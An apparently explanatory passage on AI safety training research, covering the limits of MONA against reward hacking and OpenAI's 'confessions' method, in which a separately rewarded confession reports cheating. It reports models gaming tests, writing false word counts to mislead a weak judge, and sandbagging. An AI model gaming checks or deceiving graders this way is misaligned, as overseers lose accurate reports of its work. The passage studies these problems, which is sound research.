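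Whether MONA prevents hacking depends on the source of the approval. In a test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by letting a frozen model make the later decision and scoring the result. The hacking returned because the reward for the earlier step again included information about outcomes. MONA also can't prevent a hack that needs only one step, such as writing code that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. And it would stop a model from learning a good plan if the overseer didn't understand the early steps.

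Preference training on whole responses couldn't simply adopt this method. If the only judgment comes at the end, cutting off later rewards leaves the earlier parts with no training signal. Someone would have to judge those parts separately, based on how promising they seem rather than how the response turned out.

### A separate reward for admitting failure

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way of separating rewards, in which OpenAI trains a model to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists what a good answer should have done, states whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated in its answer can keep the answer's reward and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

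The separation matters because the answer comes before the confession. If the confession's reward also counted toward the answer, training could favour answers that are easy to confess to. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of honest confessions to an obvious hack, but only 70% of honest reports on a difficult genuine attempt. A combined reward would then give the hack an extra 0.25.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward, and they don't assume that the judge is hard to fool. If a false confession would deceive the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average whenever the judge accepts it more than half the time. A model that cheated on purpose can show exactly how, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

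One test of this used a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became less accurate at detecting answers that broke the rule. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model thus learned to mislead the judge in its answers while being honest with it in its confessions.

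The honesty partly carried over to tests unlike the training tasks, where trained models were much more likely to name their misbehaviour as the reason they had failed an objective. One exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Confessions there seemed to get worse after training, mostly because models admitted to giving wrong answers without explaining that they had wanted to avoid a high score. Models were also less likely to confess when they had misunderstood the task than when they had broken a rule on purpose.

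Barak and colleagues did not compare separate rewards for the answer and the confession with a single combined reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the separation contributed. The confession also requires different information than the answer does, and that alone could explain the honest reports. Honesty in the confession didn't spread to the answer in the word-count task, where the model kept writing false counts.
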